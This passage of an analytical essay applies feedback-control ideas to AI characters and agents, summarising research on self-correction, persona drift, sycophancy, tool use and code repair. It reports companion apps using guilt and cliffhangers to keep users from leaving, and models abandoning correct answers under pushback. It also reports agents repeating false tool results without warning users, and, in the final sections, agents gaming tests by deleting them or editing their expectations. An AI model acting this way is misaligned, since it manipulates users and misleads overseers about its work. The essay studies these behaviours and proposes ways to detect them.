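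Zhao and colleagues call steps with very low scores decorative. On a standard set of mathematics problems, over 30% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a very large model, scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 60% of those written by the smaller Qwen3.6-35B. Self-checks can also be decorative. In one example, the researchers corrupted the earlier numbers but left a correct check in place, and the model still gave the wrong answer. However, making a model answer at once also stops it from writing further steps in which it might have acted on the check, so the method may give some checks scores that are too low.

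Conversely, a correction sometimes seems to operate without being depicted. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the private working of reasoning models. In one case the mistake led to a wrong answer of $20 at the end of the working, but the model then told the user the correct answer, $18. Three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family did this in 55% to 78% of cases on a set of school word problems, and corrected the mistake openly in under 6%.

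To test whether the models were ignoring the corrupted working and solving the problem afresh, Phan and colleagues hid the question and left only that working. The pattern persisted. They also tried new problems to rule out memorised answers. But recovery was again rare when the mistakes were the models' own. On the same kind of problem, the smallest R1 model produced wrong working in 17.5% of cases and still gave the right answer in 1.9% of all cases, so it recovered about one time in nine. The other three models recovered between one time in twenty and one in eleven. Like Tsui's result, this leaves open whether these models correct toward the truth or only away from text that is foreign to them.

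### An answer pushed off its subject

McKenzie and colleagues came closer to a proper disturbance test because their disturbance continued after the model began to recover. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal numbers at every token, to push explanations of everyday and technical subjects toward unrelated themes. Llama-3.3-70B, which had no special training in self-correction, was explaining how to calculate a probability when the push made it write about standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. Another model, acting as judge, scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The push continued during the second attempt, which included a stray reference to a law of optics. A steady push leaves some error in any system that corrects in proportion to the error, as in the steam engine.

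Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of 4,877 responses and improved its answer in 3.8%, while four smaller models improved theirs in under 1%. The same setup without steering produced no restarts in 7,892 responses, so in this experiment corrective language appeared only when there was something to correct.

To find out what the model was responding to, McKenzie and colleagues copied the off-topic openings into replies by the same model with the steering switched off. The unsteered model restarted its answer in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering. About 95% of its restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50% under steering. Reading the off-topic text was therefore enough to trigger a restart, so no inner detector of the steering is needed to explain it. The feedback loop can run entirely through the text, though continued steering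 makes it work worse.

After a correction, the model's text stayed on topic better than its context alone would predict. Under continued steering, the model's own text after a restart scored 54.5, while text after a clean on-topic passage of matching length scored 30.4. McKenzie and colleagues take the difference as a sign of some further resistance to steering. However, their definition included only episodes in which the second attempt improved, and the comparison texts were not selected in this way, which may explain part of the gap.

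It is also easier to teach a model to restart than to restart successfully. When Llama-3.3-70B was told to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, but about half of them still failed to help. Training a smaller model on made-up examples of self-correction also increased its restarts but did not change their success rate.

A further test would keep the reply's off-topic opening about body positions but change the goal, by making the user's question about body positions too. A system that compares its text with the question should then continue from that opening. If it starts again anyway, it was reacting to something else, such as an opening that reads oddly.

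### Drift that levels off

Over a long conversation, a character's replies can drift slowly from its instructions. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that a restoring force makes this drift level off. They had models rewrite a passage for eight turns under fixed rules about format, tone and length, while the user kept asking for things that broke the rules, such as a personal anecdote. At each turn they measured how far the model's token probabilities were from those of GPT-4.1, which stood in for a model that keeps to the goal. In one example with a limit of 130 words, a small Llama model wrote 118 words, then 170, then 160, then 125 after a reminder of the rules.

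Dongre and colleagues estimated the restoring force by fitting a line, a + b·D, to the change in distance from one turn to the next, where D is the current distance. In the earlier error equation, b is −k and a is the push d, so the resting level −a/b is again d/k. Their fits for two Llama models gave these values.

| Model | Reminders | b | Implied k | Resting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | no | −1.05 | 1.05 | 14.8 |
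| Llama 3.1 70B | yes | −1.01 | 1.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | −1.43 | 1.43 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | −2.44 | 2.44 | 17.6 |

A negative slope can appear without any correction, as it does when a die is rolled repeatedly. After a six, the next roll is usually lower, and after a one it is usually higher. The expected change is 3.5 minus the present roll, so a fitted line has a slope of −1 and a "resting level" of 3.5. Any quantity that varies around a fixed average independently of its last value gives the same slope. The 70B model's slopes are almost exactly −1, so its distances could be independent noise around a fixed level. The last row is also suspicious because its k is above 2, so the swings should grow at every turn, which contradicts the claim that the system settles. Eight turns give only seven changes to fit a line to, so none of these slopes is likely to be precise.

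The model also can't sense its distance from GPT-4.1, so it can't be correcting for that distance. It could sense the length and tone of its earlier replies, and the substitution test proposed for Marlow's 40 words would show whether it uses them to correct later replies.

The reminders don't supply the missing feedback loop, because the researchers inserted them at fixed turns regardless of what the model had just written. They still often helped. In simulated customer conversations, they lowered the average distance by 6% to 12% and raised a judge's ratings, although in the rewriting task they left the 70B model settled at a slightly higher distance.

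### Staying in character

Drift matters most for Marlow when it affects the character itself. *The Assistant Axis* measured how close a model is to its default assistant character by projecting its internal activations onto a single direction. In conversations of up to 15 turns between three models and simulated users, coding and writing kept the models near the default, while therapy-like talk and philosophical questions about AI moved them away.

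The researchers then predicted each reply's position from the user's latest message. The message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but for only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the user's latest message and much less on where it was before. This resembles a weathervane more than a ship under automatic steering. When the user returns to coding, the change of subject alone may explain why the model returns to its default character. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the user's messages also respond to the earlier conversation. To separate the effect of the latest message from that of the model's previous position, an observer could plant an out-of-character reply in one copy of a conversation, keep an ordinary reply in another, and follow both with the same neutral question.

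*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied models playing patients, students and chat partners for 10 to 60 turns. A model playing a depressed patient might become cheerful after a single exchange with the therapist. Another model compared each line with the character's description and with the character's earlier lines. For a small Llama model in open-ended conversation, 99% of lines agreed with the earlier ones, but only 62% agreed with the description. This is what one would expect if the model bases each line on the earlier ones, including those that already depart from the description.

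Abdulhai and colleagues then used the judge's scores as rewards in further training. Agreement with the description rose by 58.5% for chat partners, 37.6% for patients and 20.6% for students, and it stayed high in longer conversations. Training forms a feedback loop, since the judge detects each departure from the description and its score changes the model's weights. But the judge is absent from later conversations, and the paper's results don't show whether the trained model itself detects and corrects departures. In the error equation, the resting error d/k shrinks if the push d is smaller or the correction rate k is larger. Training may have taught the model to lapse less often (a smaller d) or to recover from its lapses faster (a larger k). Inserting a cheerful line into a depressed patient's dialogue would distinguish these, because an inserted lapse fades at a rate that depends on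 k and not on d.

*The Assistant Axis* also describes a remedy that works during the conversation. Added code measures the activation along the assistant direction at several layers and raises it to a threshold whenever it falls below. This cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that try to change the model's character, without reducing the model's scores on tests of ability. The sensor, set point and correction are all in the added code, not in Marlow's words or the model's weights, and the researchers chose the set point.

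## Correction through user replies

Every word Marlow rereads in its own reply came from the model. A user's reply comes from outside, so it can reveal an error that nothing in Marlow's text does. But the user has goals of her own, and she, rather than Marlow, may be doing the correcting.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose Marlow tells a tenant that she must give two months' notice. She had planned on one month, so she doubts the answer and types "Are you sure?" The surrounding program adds her words to the context, and Marlow's next message quotes the clause in the lease. Marlow's first message changed the tenant's state, and she reported part of that change in her reply, which altered what Marlow wrote next.

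Her reply didn't show why she sent it. A tenant who had read a different notice period on a website might type the same three words, and so might one who believes Marlow and only wants reassurance. Cruise control measures the car's speed, but a model's only evidence of a user's beliefs and moods is what she chooses to type, and she may type "thanks, that's clear" while still in doubt.

The user's silence is a bigger problem. In an ordinary chat, the program runs the model only when the user sends a message. If she closes the window, the model computes nothing further and can't respond to her absence. A system that controlled whether she stayed would therefore lose its feedback just when the error was largest. A program that messages absent users can fill this gap, but then the program, rather than the model, detects the absence.

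### What a character might hold steady

At least four variables on the user's side could be the target of such a loop. Each needs a different disturbance.

| Variable | What reaches the model | A disturbance | What control would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Agreement, doubts, counterarguments | The user reads a website that contradicts Marlow | Marlow addresses the website, and tries another argument if the doubt remains |
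| Approval | Thanks, complaints | The user calls a correct answer useless | Marlow changes its tone or its answer until the complaints stop |
| Mood | Tone, remarks about feelings | The user gets bad news from work | The character comforts her, then tries distraction if comfort fails |
| Continued presence | Farewells, shorter replies | The user has a train to catch | The character gives her a reason to stay, and a different one if she still wants to go |

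One message often affects several of these variables, so an observer needs a disturbance that affects them differently. If the tenant accepts the notice period but resents it, a character that controls the tenant's belief has nothing left to correct, but one that controls the tenant's approval does. The observer can then apply Powers's test by checking whether the variable moves less than the disturbance alone would move it.

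The grading rubric in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) lists tactics for prolonging a conversation, such as withholding information to create a cliffhanger or making the user feel guilty for having been away. It exempts chatbots whose users asked for an always-available companion. The feedback criterion has no such exemption, because a loop that keeps a user talking does so whether or not she asked for it. Her request does affect whose goal the loop serves.

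### Reflexes, adaptation and correction by the user

Suppose a user tells Wren, a companion character, that she is going to bed, and Wren answers "Already?" This could be a fixed response to the farewell, like the snake's strike, in which case whether the user stays has no effect on what Wren does next time. It could also be part of an adjustment over several turns, in which Wren's replies change according to whether the user still means to leave.

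In other cases the user does the correcting. For example, a model playing Inspector Hale might break off to mention that it is an AI. The user writes "stay in character", and Hale goes back to questioning the cook. The model left the character and returned, but it was the user who noticed the departure, by comparing the text with her idea of Hale. She is like someone who warms a room by switching a heater on and off by hand. The person and the room together form a feedback loop, although the heater has no thermostat. An observer can test whether the return depended on the user by leaving out her remark and seeing whether Hale comes back without it.

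Users sometimes keep up these corrections for a long time. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), an analysis of online communities for companion users, describes people who blamed the platform for a change in their companion, believed the change was reversible, and became trapped in long cycles of trying to fix it. The goal state in such a cycle is the companion as the user remembers it.

### How companion apps answer a farewell

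Farewells are a convenient disturbance because the user announces them. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, sent 200 farewells to each of six companion apps. GPT-4o first played the user for four exchanges of small talk. The researchers then sent a stock farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the app's next reply.

Two coders looked for six manipulative tactics, including suggestions that the user was leaving too soon, hints that she would miss something, and language implying that she needed permission to leave. PolyBuzz used at least one in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, used none.

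Several popular apps often answer a farewell the way something that wanted the user to stay would. But correction shows in what an app does after an attempt fails. The researchers recorded only one reply per conversation, so a fixed response to farewells would produce the same data.

De Freitas and colleagues also tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a farewell and received a scripted answer. Those who got a friendly goodbye sent 0.23 further messages on average, while those who read that the chatbot had one more thing to say sent 3.60. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, found that this hook worked as well after five minutes as after 15. The character's words can affect whether the user stays, which is one half of the loop. The researchers had written the answers in advance, so the experiments don't test the other half,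 in which the user's reaction would change the character's next move.

The users' reactions would have given mixed signals anyway. The researchers coded 250 conversations in which the user replied to a manipulative answer. In 75.4% of them the user restated the wish to leave, and in 42.8% the user replied politely. A system that counted messages would record success in many conversations where one that interpreted their content would record failure. One participant went on reassuring a chatbot that kept pleading. By then the scripted plea was in the context, so the model may only have been continuing that pattern.

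Testing only single replies can also miss harmful behaviour that appears in longer conversations. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten models play companions in 1,300 settings, with conversations of one, three, five and seven turns. They counted a conversation as unsafe if the companion showed the harmful behaviour under test, such as manipulation or control. The average unsafe rate rose from 9.8% at one turn to 28.1% at seven.

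That rise doesn't show that the companions pressed harder as they went on, because a longer conversation gives more chances to fail and another model played the user under instructions to apply pressure. In 16.4% of the unsafe seven-turn conversations, the companion first failed in its first reply, and in only 15.9% did it first fail in one of the last two. Among companions that had not yet failed, the chance of failing fell from about 4.6% in the first reply to about 3% in each of the last two. But the most failure-prone companions drop out of this count early, which could hide some escalation.

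Users have reported more dramatic cases. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Most of them also shared parts of their chats. One companion threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. If the correction grows with the error, a companion would be expected to react more strongly to a breakup than to a good night, but so would a model continuing a melodramatic romance. The interviews document users' experiences, but no one varied what the users said to find out what the companions were responding to.

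### A farewell withdrawn, repeated or reworded

A four-turn experiment could separate these explanations. In turn 1, the user tells Wren about her day. In turn 2, she writes "I'm going to log off now", and Wren pleads with her to stay. The experimenter then makes three copies of the conversation and continues each differently.

In one copy, the user withdraws the farewell, writing "I'm not going to log off now after all" in turn 3 and chatting about dinner in turn 4. In another, she repeats the original farewell in both turns. In the last, she writes "My taxi is outside" and then "The driver is waiting", which make it clear that she is leaving without using a standard farewell phrase. Each hypothesis predicts a different pattern of replies.

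| Hypothesis | Farewell withdrawn | Farewell repeated | Farewell reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wren reacts to the words of a farewell | A plea in turn 3, none in turn 4 | The same kind of plea each time | No pleas |
| Wren reacts to the idea of leaving | No pleas | The same kind of plea each time | The same kind of plea each time |
| The model imitates Wren's earlier plea | Pleas continue | Pleas continue | Pleas continue |
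| Wren's replies control the user's presence | Pleas stop | A new tactic when the last one fails | A new tactic when the last one fails |
| The user corrects Wren | Ordinary chat | Wren gives in and says goodbye | Wren gives in and says goodbye |

The user is no longer leaving in the withdrawn farewell, though it still contains the words "log off now", whereas in the reworded one she is leaving but doesn't use those words. Language models usually handle paraphrase well, so Wren is more likely to react to the idea of leaving than to a particular phrase. To tell whether Wren is only reacting to that idea or is controlling the user's presence, the observer needs a copy in which the user is still leaving after the first plea, because her message then shows that the plea failed, whether she repeats the farewell or rewords it.

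Several pleas in a row are weak evidence of persistence. If each farewell independently drew a plea at PolyBuzz's rate of 59%, about 35% (0.59 × 0.59) of the repeated-farewell conversations would contain pleas in both turns 3 and 4. A change of tactic isn't decisive either, since a model may vary its wording to avoid repeating itself.

The experimenter can therefore edit the conversation to change which of Wren's attempts appear to have worked. In one copy, the user answers Wren's promise of a secret with "All right, five more minutes". In the other, she ignores it and says she is leaving. Later, she says goodbye in the same words in both copies. If Wren adjusts its replies to keep the user in the conversation, it should promise a secret again more often in the copy where the promise worked. If Wren is only varying its wording, the earlier outcome should make no difference.

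### A chatbot with a known agenda

Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, compared what users thought a chatbot was doing with what its designers had made it do. They built a companion called Day, and 22 adults talked to it over an average of 26 days. Before each session, one model read the participant's whole history with Day and wrote conversational goals. The program sent these goals with every message to a second model, which wrote Day's replies.

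The program also gave Day one of two strategies. Under one, Day kept digging into a topic even when the participant tried to deflect it. Under the other, it got "bored" and changed the subject. The researchers switched strategies on fixed dates regardless of what the participants had been saying, much as a timer switches a heater on and off regardless of the temperature.

Half of the 22 participants felt at times that Day had an agenda of its own, and 16 observed it adjusting to their feedback. Afterwards the researchers showed them Day's goals and strategies, and 11 came to see some of the apparent learning as a fixed pattern. One had thought that Day learned not to go deeper with them, but Day had been using the strategy that never goes deep. A user's impression that a character is adapting is therefore poor evidence that it is. It is still some evidence, because Day's replies did vary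 with what people wrote, and most participants still considered it responsive after seeing the goals and strategies.

Twelve participants also changed their behaviour in response to Day's, and one started using exclamation marks because Day did. When a user and a character grow more alike, the transcript alone is not enough to tell which of them changed. One participant described a cycle in which her short answers led Day to change the subject, which made her more uncomfortable. If her discomfort then made her answers even shorter, this was positive feedback, because the loop was increasing the departure.

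Three participants objected when Day claimed to do human things, and Day adjusted. Another asked it to say "partner" instead of "boyfriend", but Day kept saying "boyfriend" because, it said, "partner" felt too formal. In both cases the goal was the participant's.

Day's session goals are a better candidate for a slow feedback loop, since each new set depended on the earlier conversations. Yun and colleagues didn't test whether a goal that failed in one session led to a better-aimed goal in the next one. If it did, the comparison took place in the goal-writing model, outside the conversation in which Day appeared.

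### Whether live replies persuade better than a fixed message

In persuasion experiments, the observer already knows the intended goal because the experimenter wrote it into the prompt. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main design, participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The comparison group chatted about a non-political topic. AI systems moved participants 4.6 points further than elite debaters did.

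Being more persuasive than debaters doesn't require feedback, because a pamphlet might be more persuasive too. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compares participants who read a fixed 200-word message written by a model with participants who had a live conversation. With GPT-4o, the conversation was 2.94 points more persuasive, an advantage of 41%, which implies about 7.2 points for the message and 10.1 for the conversation. With GPT-4.5, the advantage was 3.60 points, or 52%. A message written without seeing the reader's reactions thus had roughly two thirds of the conversation's effect.

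Feedback may not explain the remaining third, because the conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, and participants probably read far more than 200 words. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion depends heavily on the amount of information. When they limited the AI to human writing speeds and message lengths, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its persuasive effect dropped by 4.2 points, to the level of debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with the limited version had about as many turns (6.4 against 6.5), so it had about as many opportunities to respond to the participant. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

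For a fairer control, the experimenter could give each participant the replies that the model wrote to someone else with the same initial rating. The amount of text would be the same, but the replies would not answer what this participant wrote. If live replies still persuaded better, responsiveness would matter, though part of the difference could come from incoherence, because the reused replies will often miss the point of a question. To show that the model controls the participant's belief, the experimenter would also have to introduce a new doubt partway through and check whether the model's arguments change until the doubt shrinks.

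Whatever loop existed ended with the conversation, so nothing sensed participants' beliefs afterward or pushed them back when they drifted. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

### Giving way to the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users in order to please them, even when this makes its answers less accurate. Saying that a model agrees "in order to please" attributes a goal to it, but the experiments mostly measure whether an answer changes after a user objects.

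Suppose Marlow has given the correct notice period and the tenant insists that it is wrong. A system that controls accuracy keeps its answer, while one that controls approval changes it. If Marlow was wrong and the tenant is right, both systems change the answer, so this case can't distinguish them. An earlier benchmark, SycEval, calls a change from wrong to right "progressive" and one from right to wrong "regressive", and *FIGS* (2026) criticises it for counting both toward its overall sycophancy rate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses the same two categories and gives the challenger invented evidence even when the challenger is arguing for the correct answer. Since the evidence is fake either way, a difference between the two rates suggests that the model is using its own information about the question.

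Regressive changes are common. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that asking "Are you sure?" leads chat models to drop correct answers on 10% to 80% of items, depending on the model and the wording. Like an empty search result, the question casts doubt on an answer without indicating how to change it. The paper also notes that this rate combines how strongly the user's message influences the model with how firmly the model held its answer. The resting error d/k is ambiguous in the same way, since either a strong push or a weak correction can make it large.

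Most experiments of this kind present the objection and the user's preferred answer together. *Not One Belief* (2026) separated them and found that, for short factual answers, the stated answer accounted for almost all of the effect and the user's stance ("I think you are wrong") for very little. If approval were the controlled variable, the user's disapproval should have mattered more. The result looks more like a response to a cue, in which an answer becomes more likely because it appears in the context.

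*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found higher sycophancy rates in three models when a user's wrong opinion came over several rounds instead of one. This doesn't show whether the models were controlling for approval, because they might have been trying harder to regain it, or the wrong answer might just have appeared more often. To test for control of approval, the user could remain displeased after the model gives in. A system that corrects toward approval should then try something else, and should stop once the user is content.

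Room to reason also changes the result. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), when researchers cut replies short, sycophancy and self-correction behaved like one tendency to change the answer, so suppressing one suppressed the other. With enough room to finish reasoning, the two came apart and self-correction was the larger effect. The paper recommends checking the break-even point before calling pushback harmful. If a model is right on a share p of questions, abandons a share c of its right answers and corrects a share r of its wrong ones, pushback raises its accuracy when

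(1 − p)·r > p·c.

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right. If it abandons 10% of its right answers (c) and corrects 50% of its wrong ones (r) after users object, it loses eight right answers and gains ten. This net gain of two would count against the idea that the model merely goes along with the user. It wouldn't show that the model is tracking the user, however, because the objection may only prompt the model to try again and check the new attempt through its own text.

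### Training on ratings

*Not One Belief* describes earlier work by Sharma and colleagues that traced sycophancy partly to people's preference for answers that agree with them. Developers typically collect preferences by asking people to choose between two replies, then adjust a model's weights to make the preferred kind of reply more likely. If people also rate the next version's replies, those ratings change the weights again, creating a loop in which signals from users change what the system does.

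The feedback loop runs from one version of a model to the next. Suppose version 1 agrees with mistaken users 20% of the time, raters favour those replies, and version 2 agrees 30% of the time. Behaviour has moved toward what the raters reward, but a user talking to version 2 meets the same weights in every turn, whether she praises Marlow or insults it. Her praise becomes part of the context and can affect later replies, but it can't retrain the model during the conversation. Similarly, a clockmaker who resets a fast clock every Sunday forms a system with the clock that corrects toward the right time, but the clock does not correct itself between visits.

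Ratings may not be the main source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* reviews conflicting evidence. One group found that an internal pattern associated with sycophancy appears very early in a model's first phase of training and remains unchanged in the finished model. Another found that a model's tendency to give in to challenges grows mainly when developers train it on preferences.

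The origin of the farewell tactics is just as unclear, since De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics come from optimisation, the developers' prompts or fine-tuning. If a company kept whichever version held users longest, pleas to stay could become more common from one release to the next, even if no companion ever changed its reply because a particular user was still leaving.

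## Correction through tool results

A search engine or a set of automatic tests returns something every time the program runs it, which a user does not always do. Tool results are therefore the feedback channel to a character that is most like a thermostat's sensor.

### One repair, step by step

Suppose the housing association lets Marlow work on the code of its rent calculator, and 12 automatic tests fail. Each test runs part of the code on a case with a known answer, such as a tenant who moves in on 16 June and should owe half of June's rent.

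The model begins the repair by calling a tool to run the tests, and the surrounding program adds the result to the context. The model now computes its next tokens from a text that contains both the user's request for a working calculator and a list of 12 failures. If the mismatch between them affects the model's output, the model has compared them. The model next calls a tool to edit the code, the program writes the edit to a file, and the changed file changes the next test result. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle of coding agents as inspecting the code, proposing a patch, running the tests and revising.

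Suppose the first edit fixes a rounding function that seven of the tests depend on, leaving five failures. The second fixes the rule for part months, leaving only a leap-year case, which the third fixes. A test report gives direction because it shows the wrong answer next to the right one, whereas Marlow's empty search for the lease gave none.

An agent that uses each report to choose its next edit could produce the sequence 12, 5, 1, 0, but so could an agent that found all three bugs by reading the code and then made three planned edits without looking at any report. An observer can tell the two agents apart by interfering after the second edit.

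| What the observer does | Agent that follows a fixed plan | Agent that acts on the report |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ends with 0 failures | Ends with 0 failures |
| Returns the old report of 5 failures, though only 1 test still fails | Makes the third edit and ends with 0 failures | Reworks code that is already right, or suspects the report and runs the tests again |
| Secretly undoes the second edit and returns a true report of 5 failures | Makes the third edit and ends with 4 failures | Repeats the second edit, makes the third and ends with 0 failures |

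The open-loop agent, which follows a fixed plan, looks better when the report is stale. It finishes the job, while the closed-loop agent may act on the report and damage working code, much as a thermostat with an ice cube on its sensor overheats a warm room. The observer should therefore check whether the next edit changes with the report, rather than which agent finishes first.

Readings that are always one step old can also make a system that otherwise corrects well oscillate. Suppose Marlow keeps a petty cash account at £100 and corrects the full error it sees at each step. With fresh readings, an excess of £12 disappears in one step. If each reading is one step old, then e(t+1) = e(t) − k·e(t−1), where e is the error and k is the fraction of the observed error that Marlow corrects. With k = 1, the error runs 12, 0, −12, −12, 0, 12, 12, 0 and keeps repeating. With k = 0.25, it falls steadily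 from 12 to 9, 6, 3.75 and 2.25, so correcting a smaller fraction of the error at each step can prevent the oscillation.

### What agents do with false results

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models false tool results. They altered web search results to name, for instance, a former German chancellor as the current one, and they multiplied or divided the numbers that a code tool returned, reversing the sign in half the cases. The models put the false value in their final answers in 68.0% of cases with search and 35.5% with the code tool. Even on arithmetic problems that they solved correctly without the tool, they adopted the false result 33.5% of the time.

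This shows that tool results affect what a model writes next, but copying a value into an answer is not correcting toward a goal. A better sign of correction is that agents often made more tool calls when the results were false. In some reasoning traces, the model detected the error, questioning the result or even giving the correct value, but its final answer still repeated the false one, usually without warning the user.

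The label on a result also affects whether models accept it. When Yang and colleagues presented the same false calculations as provided by the user, the models adopted them much less often than when they came back from the code tool.

An explicit error message is easier for an agent to act on than a plausible wrong value. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports that agents missed a corrupted value in 41% of trials, including values that contradicted something else in view, such as a fuel level higher than the tank could hold. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) found a similar pattern across 2,100 runs with deliberately faulty tools. Four agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of runs. They tended to admit failure when a tool refused access, but when it returned only part of the data, up to 38% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer.

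Faults can also affect the action instead of the sensor. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes hardware errors that garbled the models' tool requests. Depending on the model, agents recovered from between 3.3% and 25.9% of the garbled requests. Sometimes the agent found that the change it had requested had not happened and issued a corrected request, which is the causal pattern the feedback criterion requires. Agents never recovered when a fault made the model produce a flood of tokens with no valid action, because the surrounding program stopped the run for lack of progress.

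### Where the comparison is made

A programmer can build a loop that repairs code without the model reading a test report. The program prompts the model for a complete repair, runs the tests and, if any fail, discards the attempt and sends the same prompt again. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of passing, the probability that at least one of five attempts passes is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The program works like a thermostat, with the model as its heater. It compares the number of failures with zero, and the model produces output whenever the program calls it.

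In the repair of the rent calculator, the program ran the tests when the model requested them and added the report to the context. In the text, Marlow reads the report and chooses the next step. None of the program's code compared the number of failures with anything, so the comparison has to happen while the model computes Marlow's words.

The observer can distinguish the two designs by hiding the report from the model while letting the program read it. The program that keeps asking for new attempts works as well as before, but Marlow can no longer use the report to correct its work. The failure counts also differ. An agent that builds on each report should usually leave fewer failures each time, while independent attempts might leave 9, 14, 3 and then 0, with no steady decline.

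Many systems split the comparison between a program and the model. The program may send the model back to work until every test passes and also show it the test report. The program decides when to stop, while the model works out the corrections. The observer has to remove the program's stopping rule to find out whether Marlow would stop at the right point by itself.

Other systems give the comparison to a separate component. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that checked an agent's work against the tools' actual output and sent back instructions for fixing it. Correct recovery rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and confident fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. So some of the correction that a user would credit to the agent began in the monitor. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar supervisor, trained to detect and correct departures from a goal during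 a long task. A check at the end can come too late, because a long series of individually plausible steps may already have led away from the goal.

### Repairs with and without test results

Lin and colleagues tested whether test reports drive the repair of software bugs by limiting coding agents' ability to run code. Three agents each tried to fix 200 real bugs under five levels of access, for 3,000 attempts in all. At the strictest level, the researchers told the agents not to run tests and left out the software that the tests needed. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, fixed 63% of the bugs under this restriction and 64% with unlimited testing. Across the two commercial agents, the gap was 1.25 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. OpenCode, running a weaker open model whose training data ended before the release of one of the two benchmarks, fixed 10% at both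 levels.

The restricted agents could still search and read the code, so they had information to work from. The more interesting explanations concern the feedback loop itself. The commercial agents finished after a single edit in 54% to 66% of cases, so there was no later edit for a test result to guide. Between 81% and 100% of their failed repairs had passed the agents' own checks, so those checks had missed the remaining errors. Only 11% of OpenCode's failed repairs passed its checks, so it usually detected its errors. It also retried more often than the commercial agents, but the retries seldom produced a repair.

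Other studies have found gains from feedback, though often mixed with something else.

- *ExecCritic* (2026) reports that the share of software problems solved rose from 67.6% to 70.9% when a model revised its repairs using tests from a separate test-writing agent.
- In *Trace2Eval* (2026), one model's score rose from 76.85 to 96.13 after it received detailed comments on its first attempt. That increase includes whatever a second attempt would have gained without the comments.
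- In *Mind the Gap* (2026), a test of office software skills, the Codex agent scored 68.8%, 32.6 points more than the same model answering in a single turn. The agent also had more tools, more software support and more chances to repair its work, and the researchers left the separate effects of these changes to future work.

Feedback can also make results worse. *AgentModernize* (2026) used eight scenarios to test a system that rewrites old business software. Adding a component that checked the new code and sent back corrections raised one scenario's score from 0 to 53.3%, but cut another's from 75.8% to 12.1% because the corrections broke parts that had worked. The average score was 23.8% without feedback and 23.0% with it. The researchers recommend returning to the best version so far instead of keeping the latest one. A thermostat doesn't need this precaution because heating one room doesn't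 usually cool another, whereas changing one function of a program can break others.

### The reading and the state

According to Powers's principle, a control system controls what it senses. A thermostat holds its sensor at 20°C, and the room stays warm only because the sensor is in the room. If the thermostat could move a lamp next to its sensor, the lamp would remove the error as well as the heater does, but the room would get cold.

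Coding agents often have a signal that shows whether they have reached their goal, such as the number of failing tests. An agent working on a rent calculator, with zero failing tests as its goal state, can fix the calculator. But it can also reach zero by deleting the failing tests, changing their expected answers, or adding code that returns the right number only for the tested cases. The feedback loop doesn't favour fixing the calculator unless another signal distinguishes that from the other changes.

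Reward hacking is raising a measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. *InferenceBench* (2026), which tests agents on making language models run faster, lists it among the main behaviours it observed under pressure to optimise. By the feedback criterion, an agent that alters a test may be entirely purposive, because it senses an error and reduces it. Its behaviour is evidence that the user misdescribed its goal, not that it has none.

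An agent can also get a misleading reading by accident. Agents often write their own tests during a repair, and *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) warns that a test with a wrong expectation can redirect the whole repair. If Marlow writes a test that expects a tenant who moves in on 16 June to owe 14 days' rent instead of 15, correct code will fail it. Marlow may then break the code by changing it to pass the test.

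An observer can find out which goal an agent is pursuing by keeping a second set of tests that the agent never sees. If the visible failures fall to zero and the hidden ones don't, the agent was controlling the visible test results rather than the correctness of the code, whether by cheating or by honest error. To tell these apart, the observer can lock the test files. An honestly mistaken agent will carry on much as before, while one that was editing the tests must change its method.

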